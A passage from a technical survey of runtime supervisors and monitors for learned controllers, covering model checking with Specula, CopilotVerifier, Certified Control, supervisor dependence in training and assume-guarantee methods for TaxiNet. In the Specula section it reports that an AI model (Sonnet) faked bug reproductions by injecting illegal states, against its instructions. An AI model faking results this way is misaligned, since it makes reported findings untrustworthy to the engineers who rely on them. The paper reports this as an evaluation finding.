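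Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems and counted 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. They reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking found 200 of the 249, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. A typical run took 3.7 hours and cost $57.

One of the bugs could easily occur in a supervisor. In SONiC, an operating system for data-centre switches, two switches exchange data and then enter a normal operating mode. The routine that sends the data ends by moving the program to the next mode. This is correct the first time, but if the other switch requests the data again later, the routine moves the program one mode too far, into an error state from which it cannot recover. A test would find this only if it sent the second request at the right moment.

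Of the violations that the agents tried to reproduce, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% were false counterexamples caused by errors in the model or the invariants. For SONiC's link manager, an agent wrote an invariant that the two gateways of a link are never on standby together. Model checking then found four separate situations in which both gateways could legitimately be on standby, such as the middle of a handover, before the agent arrived at a correct invariant.

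Specula's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. On five systems, it found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, 10 with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. In six cases, Sonnet faked a bug reproduction by injecting illegal states into the running program, although its instructions forbade this.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a faithful model or a complete set of invariants, so the method misses any bug that falls in a gap in either. Fewer than 1% of the invariants were progress properties. The 48 systems were mostly databases, agreement protocols and concurrent data structures, and none was driving or flight software. The method looks promising for a supervisor's modes and messages, but the results do not yet show whether it works for code that depends on physical quantities.

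### Monitors with a proof for the compiled code

For small supervisory programs, proof can replace sampling. NASA engineers write runtime monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates each monitor into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez et al., 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves for each monitor that the C program behaves like the original monitor.

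The proof is a bisimulation, which means that two systems stay in matching states as they run. It has three parts:

- The two programs start in matching states.
- If they match before a step, they match after it.
- In each step, both raise the same alarms with the same values.

One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. The C program stores them in an array with five slots and overwrites the oldest value each time. The tool splits the proof into small formulas for an automatic solver. Five are for the starting state and 44 are for the step, 30 of which check that the program never reads or writes outside the array.

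The 3-in-6 rule needs a similar array to store the last five commands. If the program overwrote the wrong slot, it would lose the record of a bad command too early and might not trip. A proof of this kind rules out this error for every input.

While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe memory access and incorrect C code. One bug made the compiled sign function return 1 for an input of 0, although the language defines the result as 0. A monitor that applied this function to the difference between two cars' speeds could have treated the cars as closing on each other when their speeds were equal.

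Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown drones with verified monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The equivalence proof does not cover the monitors' running time or memory use, so the engineers used randomised tests to show that both stayed within bounds. A supervisor needs the same evidence, because its safety proof assumes a command in every cycle.

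The proof has other limits:

- It relies on the C compiler Clang and covers code compiled without optimisation. If the deployed version is optimised, the engineer has to trust the optimiser.
- By default, it shows that both programs apply the same floating-point operations in the same order. It does not consider rounding, which can matter when a gap is close to its threshold.
- It assumes that the code that responds to an alarm leaves the monitor's memory alone. In the car, that code would be the switch to the fallback controller, which needs its own verification.

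It also cannot show whether the monitor checks the right thing. Both the flawed rule of three bad commands in a row and the better rule would pass.

### Generating the supervisor, then testing it completely

Engineers can also avoid translating code into a model by generating the code from a model instead. In *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors*, Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska (2022) generate a supervisor from a model of its surroundings. Their example is a workcell in which a person and a robot share a welding task. One hazard is the person standing near the active welder, and another is the person and the robot both reaching onto the workbench.

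The first step is to build a world model that includes probabilities for what the person, robot and welder do. A program searches this model for a supervisor that keeps the probabilities of accidents and hazards below required limits and otherwise performs well. It then turns the chosen supervisor into a reference state machine and C++ code for the real controller.

The code generator could contain bugs, and verifying it would take a lot of work that would have to be repeated whenever the generator changed. Gleirscher and colleagues instead test each generated program with a complete test suite, meaning that, under stated conditions, every correct program passes and every incorrect one fails. Passing the suite under those conditions therefore amounts to a proof that the program behaves like the reference.

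A finite number of tests can achieve this because any difference in behavior between two programs with few states shows up within a short sequence of commands. The first version of the bad-command counter has four states. If another program also has at most four states and ever behaves differently, some sequence of seven or fewer commands reveals it. There are only 128 sequences of seven good or bad commands, so running all of them, each from a fresh start, shows whether the two programs always behave the same. For the 3-in-6 rule, which has up to 17 states, the same bound gives sequences of 33 commands, or more than eight billion tests. Their method avoids this enumeration by deriving its sequences from the structure of the reference machine.

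The tests are conclusive only if the program has no more states than the assumed limit. A program with a hidden counter that overflows after 256 cycles would pass all 128 short tests and fail later. The generated code has a deliberately simple structure, so ordinary text-search tools can confirm that it uses the same states and conditions as the reference. The program must also be deterministic, and the test software must not skip tests or misreport results.

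The tests compare the program with the reference, which is only as good as the world model and hazard list behind it. If the person in the workcell moves in a way the model leaves out, the program can pass every test and still have no response to the hazard.

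## What cannot be shown without a model of the learned controller

If the supervisor can stop even the worst learned controller from breaking a requirement, the requirement holds for every controller, and the proof needs no model of the network. If it cannot, the requirement may still hold for the network in this particular car, but showing that takes information about this network, such as test results or a proven limit on its outputs.

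A requirement is enforceable if the supervisor can uphold it against every controller. This depends largely on what the fallback controller can do. For example, suppose the motorway car must reach its exit within half an hour. If its fallback controller can only brake, a network that always proposes braking will miss the deadline whatever the supervisor does. Now suppose engineers add a fallback controller that can drive to the exit at 20 m/s, and the exit is 20 km away. That drive takes about 17 minutes, so the supervisor can let the network waste about 13 minutes and still hand over in time. The deadline is then enforceable, provided traffic lets the fallback controller keep its speed. Eberhart and colleagues proved something similar for their car, whose preferred fallback controller could drive to a stopping point on the shoulder.

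Engineers use a learned controller because nobody can write a verified program that drives as well, so the fallback controller will never be able to do everything they want from the car.

### How often the supervisor intervenes and fails

Without a model of the network, engineers cannot prove that the supervisor will rarely intervene, because the proof would have to cover every possible network, including one that outputs full throttle in every cycle. With that network, the supervisor must intervene whenever the gap is short, and a cap on interventions would let some of the full-throttle commands through.

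In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured how much the intervention rate varies. They trained 880 networks by trial and error on three simulated tasks, including docking one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. In the results below, the same supervisor enforced the same speed limits on networks that differed only in their training. Each row is an average over ten networks, each tested in 100 runs.

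| Training | Steps per run | Steps with an intervention | Runs that docked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the supervisor | 451 | 269 | 60% |
| Without the supervisor, with a penalty for breaking a limit | 763 | 1 | 67% |
| With the supervisor | 349 | 242 | 85% |
| With the supervisor, with a penalty for each intervention | 710 | 1 | 88% |
| With the supervisor, whose commands the training data recorded as the network's own | 371 | 371 | 0% |

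A proof that the supervisor enforces the speed limits applies equally to all five rows, and it cannot be used to predict whether the supervisor will intervene once per run or hundreds of times. In the last row, the fallback controller flew the spacecraft on practically every step, and the spacecraft never docked. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the supervisor of a simulated pendulum intervened on 80.6% of steps and the system behaved much like a conventional controller.

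The probability of a failure also depends on the network. Suppose one intervention in 10,000 fails because the road is more slippery than the model assumes. A network that needs an intervention every 100 hours then causes a failure about once in a million hours, while one that needs ten an hour causes a failure about every 1,000 hours. A bound that holds for every network has to allow for an intervention in each of the 36,000 cycles in an hour, which gives 3.6 expected failures an hour, too high a bound to be useful.

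Road testing can measure the failure rate of one network, but it takes a very long time. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite a calculation that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, which is about one per 100 million miles. They add that any change to the code invalidates the evidence, so engineers would have to start again after retraining the network.

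### Safe commands that make a mission impossible

A car that stays in the left-hand lane of a motorway can be safe at every moment and still miss an exit on the right. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested supervisors on mistakes of this kind. In a motorway simulator, they gave a car a goal, checkpoints to pass, zones to avoid and a fuel budget. They then corrupted the planner's commands so that the car would skip a checkpoint, head for a forbidden zone or fall too far behind to finish within its budget. They compared six configurations, with 108 runs each, and the table shows four of these configurations.

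| Supervisor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that entered a forbidden zone | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Checks the mission rules at the present moment | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety and whether the mission can still succeed | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

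The margins of error are 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement from 44% to 73% is unlikely to be due to chance. The present-moment check found many of the faults but did not help, because by then it was often too late to save the mission. The success rate also depended on how far ahead the prediction went. It was just over 50% with a horizon of one or two steps and 72% with four, and longer horizons barely improved it.

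The planner in these runs followed fixed rules. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri replaced it with a neural network that had learned to drive in the simulator. The network completed 28% of missions without a supervisor, 25% with the driving-safety supervisor, and 75% with the predictive supervisor.

The fuel budget acts as a deadline. If every step uses fuel, and the supervisor always keeps the mission achievable with the fuel that remains, the car must finish before the tank is empty. The supervisor could then enforce completion of the mission if it had a fallback controller that could complete it from any state in which success was still possible. The fallback controller in this study only follows its lane and slows down. It had taken over at some point in all 30 runs that failed under the predictive supervisor, and 24 of those runs also broke a driving-safety limit.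 The supervisor therefore made success more likely but did not guarantee mission completion or safe driving. On runs without faults, it also rejected up to 11% of usable commands, depending on the horizon.

### A supervisor that relies on learned perception

The motorway supervisor measures the gap with radar. A supervisor that also has to keep the car in its lane must know where the lane is, which usually requires a camera and another neural network. If the learned controller uses the same network, the network's errors affect both. For example, if the network reports a clear road when a lorry is standing 20 m ahead, the learned controller proposes to drive on and the supervisor accepts the proposal.

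Under the arbitrary-output model, the perception network can report a clear road in every cycle, and no supervisor that depends on those reports can prevent a collision. Proving even G (gap > 0) therefore requires a model of that network.

Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions distort the structured description of objects and positions that runtime monitors rely on. They want perception software to report "unknown" when its operating conditions no longer hold. This should help with failures the software can detect, such as a missing image, but a network that misses a lorry with high confidence will not report "unknown".

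Giving the supervisor its own, simpler perception would avoid the shared mistakes. But Jackson and colleagues concluded that such a supervisor could not be simple enough to verify, rarely brake without cause and catch most real dangers all at once. Their example is lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, in falling snow. A simple supervisor might brake when 10% of the readings in the car's path are too close, but a motorcycle can block fewer than 10% of the pulses. If engineers lower the threshold, snowflakes will stop the car. Software that recognises snow would solve the problem but make the supervisor much harder to verify.

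### Certified Control

In Certified Control, the learned controller must supply evidence that its command is safe. It sends the supervisor a certificate containing the command, selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can leave readings out but cannot invent or alter them. A small program called the monitor then checks the evidence, which is much easier than finding it.

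For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar readings across the lane. The monitor checks that:

- every reading lies beyond the car's stopping distance
- the readings extend to all four edges of the lane's cross-section
- neighbouring readings are no further apart than a set spacing

Suppose the permitted spacing is 10 cm in both directions. Any obstacle wider and taller than that must contain at least one reading, and that reading would be too close. The controller can therefore discard readings from snowflakes, but discarding those from a real obstacle leaves a gap that the monitor detects.

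Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. When they altered the controller to wrongly discard the cables as well, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller has 2,162, including libraries. They proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the spacing argument for up to about 100 readings.

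A version for lane markings was less successful. On recordings from openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane positions. But it also rejected correct ones when the paint had faded, and it failed when queuing cars hid the lines. Each check took 0.18 seconds on average, nearly two cycles of the motorway car. In another test, one of two strips of tape was raised on a platform, but on camera they looked like an ordinary lane. Adding lidar readings allowed the monitor to detect the problem, but the monitor relied on the controller to locate the ground, so the ground-finding code had to be trusted too.

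These were small demonstrations, and the lidar tests did not include the cryptographic signatures. The method also has limits that more testing would not remove:

- The lidar monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole.
- A bug that prevents the controller from producing a certificate stops the car on an empty road, which may itself be dangerous.
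- The controller must be able to give evidence for its decisions. A single network that turns camera pixels directly into steering commands does not produce any.

Noisy sensors may cause a problem similar to the one with retried commands. The controller chooses which readings to submit, so a faulty controller could pick out the rare false ones. A single false long-distance reading might hide an obstacle only slightly larger than the permitted spacing.

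If the sensors are reliable, Certified Control can again enforce avoidance of such obstacles without a model of the perception network. How far the car gets still depends on how often its controller can produce a valid certificate.

### Networks that come to depend on the supervisor

Engineers often keep the supervisor active during training to prevent crashes. If the network proposes full throttle at a short gap and the supervisor brakes instead, the training data may pair the full-throttle proposal with a safe outcome, which can teach the network that full throttle was safe there.

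Hamilton and colleagues looked for dependence on the supervisor by testing each network with and without it. The clearest drop in performance came in two-dimensional docking, with a supervisor that simulates its fallback controller to decide when to intervene. Networks trained with this supervisor docked in 92% of runs with it and 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention during training made the drop smaller, with success rates of 73% with the supervisor and 46% without it. With the same kind of supervisor and penalty, networks that docked in three dimensions or balanced a pendulum did equally well without the supervisor. Results also varied between networks whose training differed only in the random seed, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is partly a matter of chance.

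A network can have a high success rate and still behave unsafely. In the earlier table, networks trained with the supervisor but without a penalty still docked in 83% of runs once the supervisor was removed, but they broke a speed limit on 155 of 230 steps. Networks trained with neither broke one on 132 of 261 steps, so in this case the missing penalty probably matters more than the supervisor.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a much stronger effect. They trained networks to steer three simulated robots past each other and four obstacles while a filter corrected unsafe commands. After training with a standard method, the robots collided in 98.3% of test runs with the filter off. Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. The filter turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe command, so the network never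 learns what its own proposals would have caused. It also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape one.

Their remedy addresses both causes. Training the network only on the commands that the robots executed reduced collisions to 8.0% of runs. They then generated artificial near-collisions, computed the filter's response to each and trained the network to imitate those responses. With both changes, there were no collisions in 300 runs. When the same networks controlled 16 robots instead of three, the robots collided in 7% of runs, compared with 100% for networks trained only on executed commands.

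Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that, for robots that control their velocity directly, the error in this imitation limits how far the network can break the filter's constraints. They turn this into a limit on the probability of a collision by assuming that the artificial examples adequately cover the situations the robots will meet. Like Hu's certified safety level, the result applies only to the network they measured.

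A network's dependence on its supervisor may be harmless if the supervisor stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that training behind a filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter remains in use. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), networks trained this way learn to avoid commands that the filter would override, and the paper describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Problems arise when engineers change the supervisor or count the network as a second layer of protection. A low crash rate measured with the supervisor on is no evidence that the network would drive safely if the supervisor failed.

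The evidence on penalties is mixed. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Fulton, Hunt and colleagues penalised a network for proposing unsafe moves in the Atari game Road Runner. The penalty worsened the network's performance and did not make it avoid danger.

### Three assumptions behind the proofs

Fulton and colleagues also identified three assumptions that formal verification usually makes about physical systems but that real autonomous systems often violate. Later work has relaxed these assumptions to different degrees.

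A proof about "gap" and "speed" applies only if the software has values for both, at least within known error limits. In the game Road Runner, Fulton and colleagues obtained positions by matching small reference pictures of the car and the coyote to the screen. A monitor then blocked unsafe moves, while the network learned from the whole image, so it could learn to collect bird seed, which earns points but is not in the safety model. They had no proof that the picture matching was reliable.

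Certified Control removes this assumption for obstacles above a certain size, and the filters for measurement error relax it where engineers know how large the errors can be. Zheng and colleagues point to conformal bounds, error limits calibrated on recorded examples. These bounds hold with a chosen probability if conditions resemble those in the examples.

**The designer has a complete model of how every agent may act.** The model may allow several actions in the same situation, but it must include every action that could occur. The arbitrary-output model of the learned controller meets this condition without describing how the network decides. Black-Box Simplex (2021) extended this treatment to the fallback controller. The same treatment would not work for other drivers, because a car that may do anything can always ram the one behind it. The motorway contract must therefore still assume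 a limit on how hard the car ahead brakes.

A proof based on a physical model assumes that the designer can predict the physical effect of each action. Before 2020, runtime monitors such as ModelPlex could already detect some departures from the model, but the system also needs a safe response when one occurs. Fulton and colleagues suggest that the system should identify why its prediction failed, build a corrected model and generate new control logic with a proof. In early experiments, they gave a program a list of its available actions and had it learn their effects. The program built far better safety constraints than those based on the designers' original assumptions.

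More recent proofs, including those of van Wijk and colleagues and of Wan and colleagues, still depend on a model of the plant.

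## Deriving the conditions a learned component must meet

When a supervisor cannot enforce a requirement for every possible network, engineers need to know which networks it does work with. For example, the earlier supervisor that trips after three bad commands in a row cannot limit every network to two bad commands in any six cycles. Requiring the network itself to stay within that limit would be enough, but it would also exclude a network that sometimes outputs three bad commands in a row, which is harmless because the supervisor replaces the third.

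The exact condition is that, until the supervisor trips, the network may issue a third bad command within six cycles only directly after the other two. If the network satisfies this condition, the combined system always meets its requirement; otherwise, the system can violate that requirement. Computer scientists call such a condition the weakest assumption because it restricts the network as little as possible.

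A program can compute the weakest assumption from the conventional part of the system alone. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2005) describe a form of model checking with three possible results: the component meets the requirement in every environment, it violates the requirement in every environment, or the program generates an assumption that describes exactly the environments in which the component meets the requirement. The arbitrary-output proofs correspond to the first result, where no assumption is needed.

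### The assume-guarantee rule

Let M₁ be the conventional half of a system, M₂ the learned half, P the requirement and A an assumption about M₂. The notation ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P. If there is no assumption, "true" takes the place of A. The rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The symbol ∥ means that the two halves run together and exchange signals. If the conventional half is safe under the assumption and the learned half satisfies that assumption, the whole system is safe.

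The rule works for any suitable A, including one an engineer guesses. But M₂ satisfies the weakest assumption if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P. If a network fails the weakest assumption, the system therefore violates P, at least in the model, whereas a network that fails a guessed assumption may still be safe.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The learned component is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional controller reads these estimates and commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right.

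For safety, the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline so that it does not leave the taxiway. Its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the taxiway's direction, because it would be difficult to manoeuvre from a sharper angle.

M₁ consists of the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves, and M₂ of the camera and the network. The coarsest version of M₁ divides the taxiway into three bands, with the middle one extending 2.7 m on either side of the centreline. It also divides the heading into left, roughly straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The aircraft starts in the middle band, heading straight.

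With perfect estimates, the model checker finds no violation, so the controller and the aircraft work together correctly. With arbitrary estimates, two errors are enough to cause a violation. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is in the left band, the controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up in the right band, pointing right. If the network then outputs "middle, straight", the controller steers straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

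Seven combinations of band and heading can occur in the model. For each one, some steering commands keep the aircraft within its limits:

| True band | True heading | Safe steering commands |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Straight | Any |
| Middle | Left | Straight, right |
| Middle | Right | Straight, left |
| Left | Straight | Straight, right |
| Left | Left | Right |
| Right | Straight | Straight, left |
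| Right | Right | Left |

### The algorithm

The algorithm of Păsăreanu and colleagues produces a small state machine that accepts exactly the safe sequences of signals between the two halves. It has five steps:

1. **Compose M₁ with an error automaton.** This automaton follows each run and enters an error state when the run breaks the requirement. The algorithm then hides every signal outside the chosen interface, such as the steering commands. The estimates can still take any value.
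2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If a state can lead to the error state without any further estimate, the network can no longer prevent the violation, so the algorithm treats that state as an error too. Suppose the aircraft is in the right band, pointing right, and the network reports "middle, straight". The controller's next command will take the aircraft off the taxiway, so the error now begins with the estimate.
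3. **Make the result deterministic.** Once signals are hidden, one sequence of visible signals can lead to several different states. The algorithm groups these states into a set, and treats the whole set as an error if any state in it is one.
4. **Complete it.** Some signals can never occur at a given point in M₁. The algorithm sends them to an extra state, called a sink, where anything is allowed. This avoids placing pointless restrictions on the network.
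5. **Remove the error state** and every transition into it. The remaining machine is the weakest assumption.

A second procedure extracts conditions on single images from the transitions into the error state. One condition applies when the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centreline and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network must then report that the aircraft is in the middle band and points right, is in the right band and heads roughly straight, or is in the right band and points right. Only the last report is correct, but the other two are harmless because all three make the controller turn left.

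There are six such conditions, one for each row of the table except "middle, straight", where no single estimate can cause a violation. A network that meets all six satisfies the weakest assumption. The aircraft maker that supplied the case uses the conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower bands across the taxiway:

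| Bands | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 |

The assumption stays small because it has only one state for each reachable combination of band and heading. With 101 bands and three headings there are 303 combinations, and the aircraft can reach 301 of them. But going from 51 to 101 bands made the calculation 28 times slower, and a realistic model would also need speed, finer headings and wind.

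### When the network issues the commands

If a network steered the aircraft directly, M₁ would contain only the aircraft and any supervisor, and the interface would carry commands instead of estimates. Without a supervisor, the network would have to satisfy the table above. For example, when the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right, the network would have to command a left turn. A supervisor with access to the true position could enforce the table by replacing unsafe commands, as a shield does, and the network would not have to meet any condition.

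*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) derives these conditions as formulas for continuous quantities such as speed. The engineer specifies the possible commands, the equations of motion and the safety requirement, and leaves the condition for each command blank. The program looks for the most permissive conditions that keep the system safe and always leave at least one command available.

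In their example, a train at position p must stop before a point e. Its speed is v, it accelerates at A or brakes at B, and it chooses again after at most T seconds. The program works in two stages. First it finds the states from which the train can stay safe forever. If any strategy is safe, braking forever is too, so the program replaces the endless series of choices with continuous braking and solves the equations. The result is

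e − p > v² / (2B)

Then it allows each command only if one cycle of that command ends in such a state. Braking always does. Acceleration requires

e − p > vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

This is the RSS distance for a stationary obstacle, and the program derives it automatically. With the motorway car's figures (30 m/s, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking at 6 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 s), the car needs more than 75 m to be safe and more than 79 m to accelerate. Between these distances it must brake, because that is the model's only alternative to accelerating.

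In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) extend the method to a wider class of games and to progress properties. When a controller must reach a goal, the derived conditions can let it repeat a detour any number of times, provided it can still reach the goal in finitely many steps. They prove that a most permissive solution always exists, but their practical algorithm may produce a stricter one so that a program can quickly check whether the solution allows a given command.

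An assumption about progress can be misleading if the supervisory software can make it false, because the guarantee then holds trivially. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) therefore requires an assumption to be implementable, meaning that the component it describes can satisfy it alone. The assumption must also be sufficient for the requirement and allow every run that meets the requirement.

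### Monitoring without the true position

A runtime monitor could use the weakest assumption to check the network during operation. For TaxiNet, however, the assumption relates estimates to true positions, and the aircraft uses the camera network because it has no direct access to its true position. If another sensor measured the position well enough for the monitor to check the assumption, the controller could use that sensor instead of the network.

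Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute another assumption, which refers only to the sequence of estimates. For example, from the starting position, the network may report "middle, straight" any number of times. If the network reports "left, straight", the controller turns right, and the next estimate must make the controller turn left.

An assumption about estimates alone can never be more permissive than one that includes true positions, and it is often stricter. Suppose a gust might push the aircraft one band to the right while it goes straight. After one step, it could be in the middle or right band. A right turn is safe from the middle band, but takes the aircraft off the taxiway from the right band. A monitor with access to the true position would forbid estimates that cause a right turn when the aircraft is in the right band, and allow them when it is in the middle band. A monitor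 with access only to estimates has to forbid them in both cases. With enough uncertainty, there may be no acceptable sequence of estimates, and the assumption is then empty.

The published taxiing model has no gusts. The starting position is fixed and every command has exactly one effect, so the monitor can compute the true position from the estimates it has received, and the stricter assumption has no drawback. This makes the result look better than it would for a real aircraft. If an aircraft moved so predictably, software could compute its position from the commands alone, without a camera. In practice, small deviations would add up, and the monitor could soon be checking estimates against the wrong position.

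### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

To find out how restrictive the monitor is, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known true positions. For each true position, they counted how often the network gave each estimate. These frequencies form a probabilistic abstraction, a table that replaces the camera and network in the model. Using PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, they confirmed that the aircraft with its monitor never exceeds either safety limit in this model.

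PRISM also calculated the probability that the network violates the assumption within a given number of steps. This probability tends to 1 as the run gets longer for both tested versions of the network, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate one.

The published error rates for one network show how violations arise. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network wrongly estimates 30% of the time that it is pointing left, so an aircraft in the middle band turns right unnecessarily in about 29% of steps. That turn leaves it in the right band, pointing right, where about 26% of the network's estimates fail to trigger the left turn it needs. At these rates, a run lasts an average of about 15 steering decisions before the monitor detects a violation.

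The monitor aborts the run when a violation occurs. An aborted run counts as safe in the safety result, so the aircraft needs a reliable way to stop or a pilot who is ready to take over. The airport must also tolerate a stationary aircraft on the taxiway. Almost any network will eventually trigger the monitor, so operators need to know the probability of an abort during one trip. If the monitor aborted once in 10,000 steps and a trip took 600 steps, about one trip in 17 would end early.

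These probabilities also depend on which images went into the table. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They point out that a contract cannot be used to quantify safety when the network fails to meet it, so they calculated the probability of an unsafe deviation directly, without a monitor. In the results below, each run has two stretches of 20 steps and is at least 90% likely to start on the centreline, heading straight.

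| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an unsafe deviation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure would be far too pessimistic for an aircraft that taxis only in daylight and far too optimistic for one that taxis at night.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer runs in which the order of lighting conditions is unknown. Suppose that any stretch starting within a suitable range of positions has an error probability of at most ε, and that the aircraft ends each successful stretch within the same range. Then the probability of an error in a run of k stretches that starts in this range is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 3%, the bound reaches 78% after 50 stretches.

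All of these calculations treat the network's errors as independent from one step to the next, given the position and lighting. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one wrong estimate may cause the next ten as well. The model can therefore underestimate the danger of repeated errors when the aircraft needs a correction.

### Evidence that the network meets the condition

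To complete the safety proof, engineers would have to prove ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, which means that the camera and network satisfy assumption A. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this infeasible and instead propose monitoring A during operation, or using it to test and train the network.

The six conditions on single images are easy to test. An engineer runs the network on an image with a known position and checks whether the estimate is allowed. This test is more lenient than checking for the correct estimate and more relevant to safety, but passing it on 11,108 images does not prove that the network will pass on the next one. A monitor covers every image the aircraft encounters, but it does so by aborting when the network fails. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a monitor acts earlier than a shield, because it checks the estimate before the controller has chosen a command. Unlike a shield, it cannot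 supply a safe replacement.

Later work mostly accepts weaker evidence about the learned part and tries to use it well. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework that divides a system into components with contracts, and some of the components may be black boxes. Besides proof, it discusses systematic searches for failures, probabilities estimated from simulations, and assumptions based on a manufacturer's specifications or real-world tests. Dividing a system this way limits how much evidence engineers must collect again when a network changes.

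*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which replace the perception network with a simpler model that allows a range of estimates for each true state. The range must be wide enough to include the network's actual estimates in some set of environments, but narrow enough for the whole system to remain safe. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove safety. Those proofs apply to the real system only if the data captured the full range of the network's errors. During operation, the 2026 paper's method also infers which true states could have produced the current observation and has the controller act on the riskiest of them.

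Some systems have no variable like "distance from the centreline" that a condition could refer to. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore writes requirements in terms of embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its input. One requirement is that a robot gripper must not drop an object before reaching a deposit box. Using embeddings avoids building a separate perception module to measure the object's position, but the monitor then depends on a learned representation, which can be wrong.

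### Component-based Simplex

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers write the contracts rather than deriving them with an algorithm, and the system enforces them during operation. Each component has its own Simplex arrangement, which switches to the fallback controller if the untrusted one might break the component's contract before the next decision.

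The example is a simulated rover that must visit a series of targets without running out of power. It has no map, so the only sure way to reach a charging station is to retrace its path to the last one it passed. One component plans the mission and another navigates. The planner's contract requires that the battery always hold enough energy to return to the last station. This depends on the navigator's guarantee that, when the planner commands a return, the journey back will use at most (1 + ε) times the energy of the journey out.

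From this promise, engineers can derive the planner's switching rule without examining how the navigator works. The planner must order a return when the battery level falls to

E_step + E_turn + E_back + (1 + ε) × E_out

Here E_step is the most energy the rover can use before the planner's next decision, E_turn is the energy it needs to turn around, E_back is the most energy it could need to undo that step, and E_out is the energy it has used since the last station. The safety proof applies the assume-guarantee rule to the two components in turn.

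Only the navigator's fallback controller satisfies the energy guarantee, so the navigator must switch to it when the planner switches to its own fallback controller. The paper calls this coordinated switching. If each component switched independently, the planner could order a return while the navigator's ordinary controller used up the remaining energy on a detour.

In a simulated run, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of energy out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The simulation had no sensor or motor errors, and ε was zero. A return journey that used 0.3% more energy would have emptied the battery, so a real rover would need a larger ε, based on measurements of how accurately it retraces its path.

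The paper leaves open how engineers should find suitable contracts. Assumption generation could help, because it calculates what one component needs from the others. Component-based Simplex adds a way to make the condition true when the learned controller violates it, which assumption generation lacks. This works for the rover because engineers can write a simple, verified program that retraces a path. It would not work as well for TaxiNet, because the aircraft would need a verified program that estimates its position.

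## Partial models taken from the learned controller

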